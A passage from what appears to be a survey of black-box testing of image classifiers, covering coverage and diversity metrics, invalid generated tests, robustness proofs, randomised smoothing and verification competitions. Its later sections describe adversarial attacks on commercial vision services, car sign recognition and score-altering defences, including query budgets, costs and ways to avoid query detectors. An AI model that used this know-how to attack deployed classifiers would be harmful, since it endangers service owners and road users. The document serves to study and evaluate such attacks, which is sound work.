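| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The seven coverage criteria have 18 significant results out of 210. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage does little better than a measure unrelated to faults. This agrees with the earlier criticism of neuron coverage.

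Geometric diversity clearly does better, but its correlations are modest, mostly between 0.25 and 0.39. At a correlation of 0.31, differences in diversity account for about a tenth of the variation in how the sets rank by faults found. The result is also oddly regular, since with only 60 sets per setting, a true correlation of 0.31 should reach significance in about 20 of the 30 settings. An independent repeat would be valuable.

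Another reason for caution is that the diversity score and the fault clusters both use VGG-16 features. A test set spread widely over these features could reach more clusters of any kind, regardless of how the network under test behaves. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this effect by clustering the whole test set, including the images the network got right. On two networks, sets that reached more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This is reassuring, but using features from a different network to find the fault clusters would be a stronger test.

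In preliminary experiments, they also found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of images misclassified. A tester should therefore expect a more diverse set to reveal more kinds of failure, but not a higher misclassification rate.

### Choosing which images to label

A tester who receives confidence scores can also look for images the network is unsure about. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) combines geometric diversity with the Gini score, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared confidence scores. The four scores in the earlier example, 0.25, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45, give a Gini score of 0.685. If the network were surer, with scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the Gini score would be 0.06.

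DeepGD searches for a set of images with a high average Gini score and high diversity. It starts from 700 random sets, each as large as the labelling budget allows, and improves them over 300 rounds. To make a new set, it sorts the images in two existing sets by Gini score and joins the top part of each. It also replaces weak images at random, taking the 2% of a set with the lowest Gini scores and swapping out the half of them that add least to diversity. At the end, it keeps the sets that no other set beats on both measures and chooses the one closest to the best value of each measure.

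On one CIFAR10 network, replacing the second step with ordinary random swaps cut the share of faults found from 60% to 49%.

This share is the number of faults found divided by the most that a set of that size could reveal. If a network has 141 faults and the tester labels 100 images, the set can reveal at most 100, so finding 39 gives 39%. The table averages the published results over the same six pairings.

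| Selection method | Faults found with 100 images | With 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47% | 72% |
| Lowest top confidence score | 44% | 70% |
| Highest Gini score | 42% | 68% |
| Surprise, distance version | 30% | 56% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 14% | 31% |
| Random | 12% | 31% |

Nearly all the gain over random selection comes from choosing images the network is uncertain about. A tester can get most of it by sorting the images by their highest confidence score and labelling the least confident ones, which takes no search and no second network. DeepGD adds two or three percentage points on average and was more consistent. On one MNIST network with 300 images, for example, choosing by Gini score alone found 44% of the faults, while DeepGD found 54%. The test also favours DeepGD, because it selects for diversity in VGG-16 features and the faults are defined using the same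 features.

The images that DeepGD chose were also more useful for retraining. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added 300 of them to the training data and tested the retrained networks on rotated, blurred and otherwise transformed images. On average, the networks gained 38% of the improvement they got from training on all the transformed images, compared with 32% for the next best selection method.

The networks in these experiments were only 83% to 88% accurate, even on MNIST. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained some of them to leave room for improvement. A better network makes fewer mistakes, and selecting images by uncertainty will miss the confident ones. In 2018, a network classified the altered red light as green with 95% confidence. That gives the image a Gini score of about 0.1, so a tester who started with the most uncertain images would label it among the last.

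### Covering the range of possible inputs

No geometric diversity score shows that a test set is diverse enough, but input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues introduced, has a maximum of 100%. To measure it, according to *TEASMA* (2023), the tester first trains a variational autoencoder on the network's training data. This model compresses each image into a few numbers, called latent features, and rebuilds the image from them. Ideally, each latent feature controls one visible property, such as the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes.

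The tester then divides the range of each latent feature into sections and counts the combinations of sections that the test images reach. Ten features with ten sections each give 10 billion full combinations, far too many to test. Software testers have long handled this problem by covering combinations of only a few features at a time. If the tester covers two at a time, there are 45 pairs of features with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 in total. Each image covers 45 of these, so a set needs at least 100 images to reach 100%.

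Suppose a test set contains slanted digits and thick digits, but none that are both. A tester would find this gap by measuring coverage of pairs of features, but not by measuring coverage of each feature separately. Images unlike the training data don't count towards coverage, so a tester can't raise it by adding pictures of noise.

Input distribution coverage can be measured without access to the network, but it requires the network's training data or very similar data, which an outside tester may not have. The result also depends on how well the autoencoder separates the features and, as with k-multisection coverage, on how many sections the tester chooses. A test set's coverage is the same whatever network is under test, and even at 100% coverage the network can still fail on other images in the same sections. Guo and colleagues also list CIT4DNN, a tool that uses combinations of latent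 features to generate diverse and rare images instead of measuring an existing set.

Latent features can be hard to interpret. DeepHyperion, a tool that Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues published in 2021, instead uses features that people choose and can name, such as the brightness and slant of a digit. Two such features form the axes of a grid. The tool alters existing digits, measures where each new one falls on the grid, and keeps the digit in each cell that comes closest to being misclassified.

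The map shows which kinds of digit cause failures. For example, failures might be common among faint, strongly slanted digits and rare elsewhere. This is easier to act on than a diversity score, because an engineer can collect more faint, slanted digits for training. Empty cells are harder to interpret, because the search may have failed to reach them or no such digit may exist. The map also can't reveal a weakness that depends on a feature it doesn't include.

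### Where failures begin

DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella published in 2020, searches for pairs of very similar inputs, one that the network handles correctly and one that it gets wrong. Each pair marks a point on the boundary where failures begin. DeepJanus collects pairs that differ from one another, to show where this boundary lies for many kinds of input. Label-only attacks also search along the boundary, but for the point nearest to one original image.

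DeepJanus represents each handwritten digit as a set of curves and moves their control points, which produces a differently drawn digit without the scattered bright pixels of the 2018 search. If the misclassified member of a pair is still a clear digit, the network has a fault. A network that makes mistakes only after the digits become unreadable has done as well as can be expected.

Riccio and Tonella applied the same idea to the lane-keeping component of a self-driving car. A well-trained version began to fail almost entirely on unrealistic roads, while a poorly trained version began to fail on many realistic ones. Counting failures alone would not reveal this difference, because a thorough enough search can find failures in both versions.

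### Finding what the failures have in common

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes SAFE, a method for working out what causes a network's failures once a tester has hundreds of them. The researchers worked with IEE, a company that makes systems to monitor the inside of vehicles. Their earlier tool, HUDD, grouped failures using heatmaps that show which neurons contributed to each wrong answer. Computing these heatmaps required changes to the network's software, which a company cannot make when it buys a finished network from a supplier.

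SAFE needs only the misclassified images. It extracts their features with a network already trained on ImageNet, reduces the number of feature dimensions, and groups the images with the same kind of density-based clustering used to count faults. Engineers look at a few images from each group and try to identify what they have in common. For example, if the network being tested detects which way a driver is looking, every image in one group might show a closed eye.

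The engineers then supply a new collection of unlabelled images. SAFE picks out those that resemble the failure groups, and the engineers label only these, so the labelling effort goes to situations in which the network has already failed. SAFE then retrains the network on the original training data and the newly labelled images.

Attaoui and colleagues tested SAFE on six networks and report improvements of up to 35% over the original networks, though typical gains should be smaller. They also found that SAFE generally did better than HUDD and other alternatives while using less time and memory.

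SAFE needs no access to the network's internals, but it provides less information than HUDD. HUDD's heatmaps show what influenced a particular wrong answer, while SAFE's groups only show which misclassified images look alike. If most images in a group are dark, darkness may be causing the errors, or the images may share some other feature that does. An engineer could check by brightening some of the misclassified images, darkening some correctly classified ones, and querying the network again. This check also needs no internal access and takes only a few queries per group.

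### Is the generated image still a valid test?

Real photographs have correct labels, even if someone has to supply them, but a generated image may be meaningless and have none. A network that gives a strange answer to such an image has not necessarily failed. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), Dola and colleagues point out that earlier test generators, including TensorFuzz, don't check whether their images follow the distribution of the training data.

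A generated image can be an invalid test input in two ways. It may no longer be recognisable as anything the network should handle, such as a digit that has turned into a scribble. Or it may clearly show a different class. For example, if a generator closes the top of an open 4, the result may look like a 9. A network that classifies the image as a 9 is then right, but the generator keeps the original label of 4 and reports a failure.

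Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated images are invalid. They examined the output of five generators on three classification tasks, using two automated validators and 220 human assessors. According to the automated validators, 84% of the generated images were valid. Some of the valid images did not keep their expected label, so testers can use fewer than 84% of the images without checking them.

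Invalid images distort a failure count most when they are more likely than valid ones to produce a "wrong" answer. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, of which 840 are valid. If the network misclassifies 5% of the valid images and gives an unexpected answer to 90% of the invalid ones, the test produces 42 real failures and 144 false ones. More than three-quarters of the reported failures are false, even though 84% of the images are valid. Testers should therefore check the reported failures themselves rather than rely on the overall share of valid images.

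An automated validator can remove many scribbles with little effort by rejecting images that don't resemble the training data. But it may also reject images of unusual but real situations, which are among the most valuable tests. It can't catch the 4 that became a 9, because a clear 9 resembles the training data. Catching that kind of error takes a person, or a second classifier that doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

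Newer generators based on diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can produce much more realistic photographs from a class name or a written description. This should reduce the number of scribbles, but the label can still be wrong. A model asked for a wolf in snow may draw a husky, and a classifier that answers "husky" would be right. Small adversarial changes largely avoid this problem, which is one reason to keep testing with them even though they cover only a tiny part of the images a camera might capture.

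## Can black-box testing show that a network is safe?

Wicker and colleagues claim that, under certain conditions, a search that finds no adversarial examples proves that none exist within the chosen distance of the original image. They propose checking a grid of images spaced so closely that the network's classification cannot change between them.

### The grid argument

A grid image differs from the original by a whole number of steps of size τ in every value. If τ is 0.1 and the original has just two values, (0.5, 0.5), then (0.6, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) are grid images but (0.55, 0.5) is not. Only a finite number of grid images lie within a distance d of the original, so in principle a search can check them all.

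Theorem 2 covers the images on the grid. The 2018 game can reach every grid image, so if both players cooperate and the search runs to completion, it finds the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If this search finds none within distance d, no grid image within that distance is adversarial.

Theorem 3 extends this result to the images between grid points. It assumes that whenever the network classifies a grid image correctly, it also classifies every image within an L1 distance of τ/2 correctly. Wicker and colleagues call a grid image with this property a "misclassification aggregator". If every grid image has this property and none is adversarial, there should be no adversarial examples within distance d.

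A tester can't check this property by querying grid images, because it concerns all the images around them. Theorem 4 therefore replaces it with a condition on two numbers. The Lipschitz constant ħ limits how fast the network's confidence can change: moving an image by an L1 distance of r changes its confidence in the original class by less than ħ·r. The other number, ℓ, is the smallest change in that confidence that ever accompanies a change of class. The grid is fine enough if

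τ ≤ 2ℓ/ħ

For example, if ħ is 4 and ℓ is 0.1, τ can be at most 0.05. The confidence for an image within τ/2 = 0.025 of a grid image then differs from the grid image's by less than 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, which is too little to change the class.

### Why the proof fails

In Theorem 4, ℓ is zero for any network that ever changes its answer, so the theorem requires τ ≤ 0, which no grid can satisfy. Wicker and colleagues define ℓ over all pairs of images in different classes, including pairs just either side of a decision boundary. Suppose a network with two classes gives the first class a score of 0.501 on one side and 0.499 on the other. These scores differ by only 0.002, and the scores of two images closer to the boundary would differ by even less, because the Lipschitz condition forces the difference towards zero as the images move together.

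Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images. Most of those images are far from any boundary, so the estimate will be positive, but a tester who relies on it can produce an apparent proof that an unsafe network is safe.

In a simple example, each image has a single value and the network has two classes, A and B. The score for A is 0.9 for values from 0 to 0.7, except in a V-shaped dip between 0.34 and 0.46, where it falls to 0.3 at 0.40. Beyond 0.7 the score falls to 0.1. It never changes faster than 10 per unit, so ħ is 10. The tester has two labelled images, one at 0 (score 0.9) and one at 1 (score 0.1), so they estimate ℓ as 0.8. The condition then allows τ = 0.16. The grid images at 0.16, 0.32 and 0.48 all score 0.9, so the tester declares everything within 0.5 of the first image safe, although the network misclassifies the image at 0.40.

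The regions around the grid images also leave gaps between them. With two values per image, the points within an L1 distance of τ/2 of a grid image form a diamond. The diamonds touch only at their tips and cover half the plane. The centre of each grid square is an L1 distance of τ from the nearest grid image, twice as far as the diamonds reach. With n values, the diamonds' counterparts cover 1/n! of the space, which is a sixth for three values and about one part in 3.6 million for ten.

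This gap also affects Theorem 3. Wicker and colleagues state that the regions must cover everything within d, but only as a condition for using distances other than L1. L∞ would have worked better, because its regions are squares of side τ that fit together without gaps.

The 2018 experiments came with no guarantee in any case, because they used neither small steps nor completed searches.

### What DeepGame repaired

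In the DeepGame paper, Wu and colleagues replaced both faulty steps. Instead of ℓ they used g, the margin between the top two scores at each grid image, which a tester can measure with one query if the network returns its scores. They also enlarged the regions to reach the centre of each grid cell. For images with n values, the distance r from the centre of a cell to the nearest grid image is

r = nτ/2 under L1, √n·τ/2 under L2, and τ/2 under L∞

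Each class now has its own Lipschitz constant. Moving an image by r lowers the score of the predicted class A by at most ħ_A·r and raises the score of another class B by at most ħ_B·r. The class therefore can't change if, for every other class B,

r ≤ g / (ħ_A + ħ_B)

If every grid image in the region meets this condition, the maximum safe radius is either equal to the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid or smaller than it by at most r.

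If the region contains a failure, the condition can hold only if its two sides are exactly equal. Some grid image is then within r of the decision boundary. The margin is zero on the boundary, so that image's margin can be at most r·(ħ_A + ħ_B). In practice, testers can use the theorem to prove that a region without failures is safe, but not to determine how close a failure they have found is to the nearest one.

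The grid is also enormous. Suppose that for an MNIST digit the smallest margin is 0.4 and each Lipschitz constant is 2. Then r can be at most 0.1, and because √784/2 is 14, τ can be at most about 0.007 under L2. If each pixel either stays the same or moves one step, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible grid images, all within an L2 distance of 0.2 from the original. Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve the game grows exponentially with the number of values in the image.

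Queries alone can't establish a Lipschitz constant for a network. Wu and colleagues assume that the tester knows one and suggest tools such as CROWN, which calculates bounds from the network's weights. Two queries give the average slope between two images, which shows that the constant is at least that large, but the slope may be steeper somewhere between them. For any finite set of queries, another network could give all the same answers and still fail on an image in between. No number of queries can therefore prove that a continuous range of images is safe without some further assumption about the network.

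If the network's Lipschitz constants are known, one query is enough to prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of an image. For example, if the image has a margin of 0.98 and each class's Lipschitz constant is 2, that distance is 0.98/4 = 0.245. DeepGame's A* search uses the same calculation for its lower bounds.

### What the bounds were worth

Wu and colleagues ran DeepGame on an MNIST image of a 4. Monte Carlo tree search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, and the A* search proved that there was none within 0.012. The nearest adversarial example could therefore be anywhere between these two distances, and the larger is more than 200 times the smaller.

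The proven part is tiny. In an ordinary image with 256 brightness levels, a distance of 0.012 allows one pixel to change by three levels or nine pixels by one level each. The A* search was also slow, with each round taking minutes at first and up to hours once the tree had grown. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test on parts of the same digit with a fixed number of rounds, the gap between the two bounds widened as they included more pixels. This test used DeepGame's grey-box pixel groups rather than SIFT features.

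They got a narrower range for an easier question, which is how much the most robust feature of an image must change to cause a failure. Player I now works against player II by picking the feature in which a failure is hardest to reach. In their illustration, changing two pixels is enough to fool the network if the pixels can be anywhere in the photograph. If they must all be in one feature, it takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass, so the grass is the most robust feature.

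For a CIFAR10 picture of a ship divided into ten features, DeepGame found that every feature is fragile at L2 distances above 1.75, while at 0.48 at least one is robust. In three of the features, changing a single value caused a misclassification. A tester could use such results to find the weak parts of an image, but a real attacker wouldn't limit changes to one part.

### When a tester can try everything

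If the network accepts only ordinary image files, each pixel value has 256 levels, and a grid with steps of one level contains every valid image. No valid image then lies between grid points. If the network also always gives the same answer for the same image, checking the whole grid proves safety without a Lipschitz constant.

Black-box testing can show that a network is safe against a very small set of changes to an image by trying every one. A 28×28 digit has 784 pixels, and each can change to 255 other levels, so there are 199,920 ways to change one pixel. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute, a tester could try them all in under two hours. If the network classifies every one correctly, no single-pixel change can fool it on that digit. Changing two pixels allows about 20 billion combinations, which would take 21 years at the same rate. If the changed pixels can only be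 fully black or white, there are at most about 1.2 million combinations, which would take about 11 hours.

A black-box tester can prove that a network is safe against a few kinds of change to a few pixels, one image at a time. It can't do this for faint changes to the whole picture because there are too many combinations to test.

### Bounding the failure rate

A tester who can't check every image can still bound how often the network fails on random ones. If the network fails on a fraction p of images from some distribution, the chance that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 0.3% and n = 1,000. So after 1,000 draws without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, this limit is about 3/n, so bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure.

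Testing on random samples needs only labels and no knowledge of the network, but the result applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. The samples must also be independent. The 10,000 queries of a failed attack don't count, because the attack chose each image based on the network's earlier outputs.

A low failure rate under random noise is weak evidence that a network resists adversarial examples. Suppose the decision boundary near a CIFAR10 image is flat and 0.2 away under L2, and a tester moves each of the image's 3,072 values up or down by 8/255 at random. The noise has an L2 length of 1.74, almost nine times the distance to the boundary, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.031. Reaching the boundary would take a component 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in ten billion tries, so a thousand noisy copies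 would almost certainly all pass. HopSkipJump found adversarial examples at a median L2 distance of 0.21 on CIFAR10 with 5,000 queries.

In 2019, Webb and colleagues published a way to estimate such small failure rates using multilevel splitting, a technique for simulating rare events. The tester draws, say, 1,000 altered images and keeps the 100 whose scores are closest to a misclassification. The 100th-closest score becomes the threshold. The tester then copies the 100 images to make 1,000 again and moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the image back below the threshold. The next stage again keeps the tenth that are closest to a misclassification. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so estimating a failure rate of one in ten billion takes ten stages. With 20 steps per image at each stage, that is about 200,000 queries, whereas simple sampling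 would need tens of billions.

The method needs confidence scores, and its result is an estimate rather than a guaranteed limit. It can miss failures that are confined to a small region away from the low-margin images, because the copies can all move elsewhere.

The failure rate also depends on which images the network will receive in use. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues (2021) base their reliability estimates on this expected use, which engineers call the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often an input will fall in each cell and how often the network fails there. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results.

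As a simple example, suppose the cells are weather conditions, and 90% of a camera's pictures show clear weather, 9% rain and 1% fog. The network fails on 0.1% of the clear pictures, 1% of the rainy ones and 20% of the foggy ones. The overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2% = 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from fog. If fog is actually three times as common, at the expense of clear weather, the rate roughly doubles to 0.78%. The tester may therefore gain more from better weather records than from more queries.

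### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how a tester can get a real guarantee against adversarial examples from queries alone, though for a modified classifier. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, asks the network to classify each one, and returns the most common class. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then keeps its answer for every change with an L2 length below

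R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

This works because the noise around the original image largely overlaps with the noise around a slightly altered one, so both images produce many of the same noisy copies and the vote can't change much. An alteration of length 0.64 moves the bell curve by 0.64/0.5 = 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, that lowers the top class's share from 90% to 50% and raises the runner-up's from 10% to 50%, so the top class still wins under any shorter alteration. The argument holds for any network, however steeply its scores change, so it needs no Lipschitz constant.

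The tester has to estimate p_A from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993. Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up class gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as many queries increases it by only about half.

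The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the network the tester was asked to test. A traffic-light classifier might label nearly all noisy copies of a picture "red" but label one exact version, with a single white pixel, "green". The smoothed classifier would be safe on that picture even though the original network is not. To benefit from the guarantee, the owner has to use the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for every decision.

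The network must also classify images accurately after the noise is added. With σ = 0.5, the typical change to each value is half the brightness scale, and an ordinary network does badly on such images. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, which a tester without access to the training can't do. Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 distance of 0.5, meaning that it was correct and provably stable on that share of test images. Such distances are small for changes spread over a whole photograph. On a 224×224 colour image, an evenly spread change stays within a radius of 0.64 only if each value changes by less than half a brightness level.

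### What verifiers can prove with the weights

Tools that use a network's weights can now prove much more than they could in 2018. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest between 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer can output for any image in the region, and splits the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose. In the main track, which also included networks that don't classify images, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one wrong answer. On two CIFAR-100 networks, the larger of which is almost a standard ResNet-18, it solved 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each, even though the set left out the easiest ones. A separate run used a CIFAR-10 network that was trained to make proofs easier and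 classified only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 35.5% of the test images at an L∞ distance of 8/255 and ran out of time on 1.3%.

A verifier's answer can be wrong if the verifier's software is unreliable. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the competition. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so a verifier's answer may not match the network's behaviour very close to a decision boundary. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs of safety along with their answers. For larger networks, the tool NNV can switch to a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

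One entrant, SobolBox, treated the networks as black boxes. It spreads its queries evenly over the allowed inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs, partly with Sign-OPT. If the range of observed outputs contains no violation, it reports the network as safe. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox finished 12th. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it found 42 of the 47 known violations and gave no wrong answers. On 21 problems with image-generating networks, also with five free inputs, it found 10 of the 12 violations that the best tools found and gave two wrong answers, probably by declaring the other two cases safe. It did not enter the CIFAR-100 contest, where each image has 3,072 values.

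## What do these tests say about a classifier in use?

Most of the attacks described so far ran against networks on the researchers' own computers. A classifier in use is part of a larger system, which may compress the picture before the network processes it, round the network's scores, block suspicious users or wait for several pictures before acting. Any of these can stop an attack that works in the laboratory.

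### Commercial image services

Researchers have often targeted Google's Cloud Vision service. It returns a list of labels with scores, and the length of the list varies from picture to picture. According to *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), the scores seem to be neither probabilities nor a network's raw scores. A label that drops off the list has no score, so a tester can't always compute the margin.

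SimBA still works under these conditions. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), it lowered the highest score among the service's original top three labels and succeeded on 70% of 50 images within 5,000 queries each. A low-frequency version of the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 25%. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) gives Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so using 5,000 queries on one image costs $7.50.

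That paper also tested only 50 images on Google's service, because of cost. With 50 images, a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 81%. Other commercial tests are just as small. For example, *RAID* (2025) tested two commercial detectors of AI-generated pictures on 50 pairs of original and altered images, and describes its results as preliminary.

A tester with surrogate models needs far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) makes one altered image that fools a weighted group of 20 public surrogate networks and sends it to the target. If that fails, the attack raises and lowers the weight of one network, makes a new image for each setting, and keeps the setting that works better on the target. It changed Google's top label on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries and an L∞ limit of 12/255. At Google's 2020 price, the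 test would have cost about 44 cents.

That success rate uses a generous definition, which counts a change in the top label as a success. Google's service usually returns about ten labels per picture, and several can be right at once. If "dog" and "mammal" swap places at the top of the list, the top label changes but is still correct. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), which tested a Baidu service with more than 100,000 categories, also used a stricter definition that requires the right class to drop out of the top five. Its attack did at least 5% better than the others under both definitions, though on only 60 images.

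Adversarial examples made entirely on surrogate models also fool several Chinese services. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports how often four of these services still labelled images correctly. GRA (2023) and MI (2018) are earlier attacks.

| Images | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
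| Unaltered | 81.3% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 64.3% | 60.3% |
| Altered by GRA | 25.3% | 17.5% | 14.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Altered by MI | 44.8% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 25.0% | 31.1% |

The attacks also work on live services. But the services got about 40% of the unaltered images wrong, at least by the labels used in the test, so counting every wrong answer on an altered image as a success would greatly overstate the attacks' effect. The most effective attack also depends on the service. On Huawei's, the 2018 attack was more effective than the newer one.

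### Road signs and real cars

Wicker and colleagues used a printed traffic light to fool a detector running on its own. In a car, the detector's output goes through further processing before it reaches the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, and reports that its altered signs consistently fooled the car in real driving.

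Such success was rare in a broader test. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed the stickers using two surrogate detectors and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so the test covered 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign.

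The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred between academic models. The reported rates were also poor predictors of how individual attacks performed. The attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

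Wang and colleagues' explanation is that many cars store the signs they detect. They put a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. With an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten such moments, the attack succeeds only 35% of the time. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one mistaken detection is enough. With an independent 10% chance at each of the ten moments, that attack succeeds 65% of the time.

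Memory can't explain most of the attacks' failures in this test, however. All six attacks failed on the car without memory, and the only car they fooled had it. A simpler explanation is that stickers that fooled the surrogates didn't fool the cars' own detectors.

Wang and colleagues also tested a narrow range of conditions, driving at 5 mph on a car-park roof on sunny afternoons, with three runs per combination. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing in all three runs. The results show that an attack's success on academic detectors is weak evidence about a particular car, but they don't show that the cars are safe. For the car that failed, the danger was greater than the published attacks had suggested.

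### Compression, rate limits and watchful services

Compression can remove faint changes to an image. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of cats so that a local network classified them as dogs, then saved them as JPEG files and measured the "dog" score again. They compared four attacks: SimBA; its frequency-domain version, SimBA-DCT; Square Attack; and their own, ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates to produce smoother changes. They also tested whether an automatic detector and 127 people would notice the changes.

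| Attack | Lost less than 0.05 of the score after JPEG | Detector's AUC | People who saw little or no alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |

The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random altered image a higher suspicion score than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Square Attack's blocks and stripes are easy for both the detector and people to spot. More than half of the respondents rated its changes "very much visible", and more than half gave SimBA's changes the same rating.

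The images in the survey had an L∞ limit of 0.05, the same as in many of the ImageNet tests described earlier. If people can easily see changes within that limit, then staying within it doesn't guarantee that a change is slight, as the definition of an adversarial example requires. But the respondents were looking for alterations, and people who see a picture in passing would probably notice less.

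The paper's claim that ECLIPSE keeps its "adversarial success" in 89% of cases after compression is too strong. That figure counts images that lost less than 0.3 of their "dog" score. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5, so the score of such an image might drop to 0.25, and the image would no longer be classified as a dog. The comparison is also weak evidence about attacks on live services, where the search can adapt to any compression the service applies before each answer. A tester should therefore send pictures through the whole system, including its usual compression and resizing.

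Some services might add preprocessing designed to remove adversarial changes. *PuriDefense* (2024) tested such a defence on one picture of a dog, using Google's service. Without the defence, the Boundary Attack found an almost invisible change that removed "dog" from the top five labels, but with the defence it found none. A single picture can't show how well this works in general.

Rate limits slow testing but rarely prevent it. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 requests per minute on its free tier and 10 per second by default on its paid tier. An attack with 5,000 queries would take more than four hours on the free tier and just over eight minutes on the paid tier.

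Rounded scores are a bigger obstacle for attacks that measure slopes. In the earlier finite-difference example, the two queries returned margins of 0.20002 and 0.19998. A service that rounds to two decimal places returns 0.20 both times, so the measured slope is zero. Rounding should affect Square Attack less, because that attack makes large changes to the image.

A service can also look for suspicious runs of queries. Query-based attacks send hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely do. Detectors such as Blacklight, which Huiying Li and colleagues presented in 2022, store a compact fingerprint of each picture and flag new pictures that closely match earlier ones. Later research showed that attacks can be adapted to avoid such detectors. Adversarial examples made on surrogate models may need only one query each, which leaves no run to detect.

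If the service blocks a tester after 200 queries, the test has measured the detector rather than the classifier. An owner can measure both by running the search once with detection off and once with it on.

### Defences that alter the scores

A service can also return misleading scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) keeps the predicted class but changes the margin between the top two scores. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals and each interval into narrow strips. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in every second strip and rises in the others.

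For example, suppose an attack has reached an image with a true margin of 5.1, measured in the network's raw scores. With the published settings, the defence returns a margin of 5.37. The next image has a true margin of 5.0, but it falls in a strip of the other kind, so the defence returns 0.30. The attack keeps this image because the margin appears to have dropped sharply. A third image has a true margin of 4.0, which is closer to a misclassification, but the defence returns 0.60, so the attack rejects it. Small steps now all appear to increase the margin, so the search is stuck.

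Fu and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. They also tried versions adapted to the defence. The most successful was based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts an image that looks worse for the attack. The table gives the share of images still classified correctly.

| Network | Standard attack, no defence | Standard attack, defended | Annealing attack, no defence | Annealing attack, defended |
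|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 61.5% | 66.3% |
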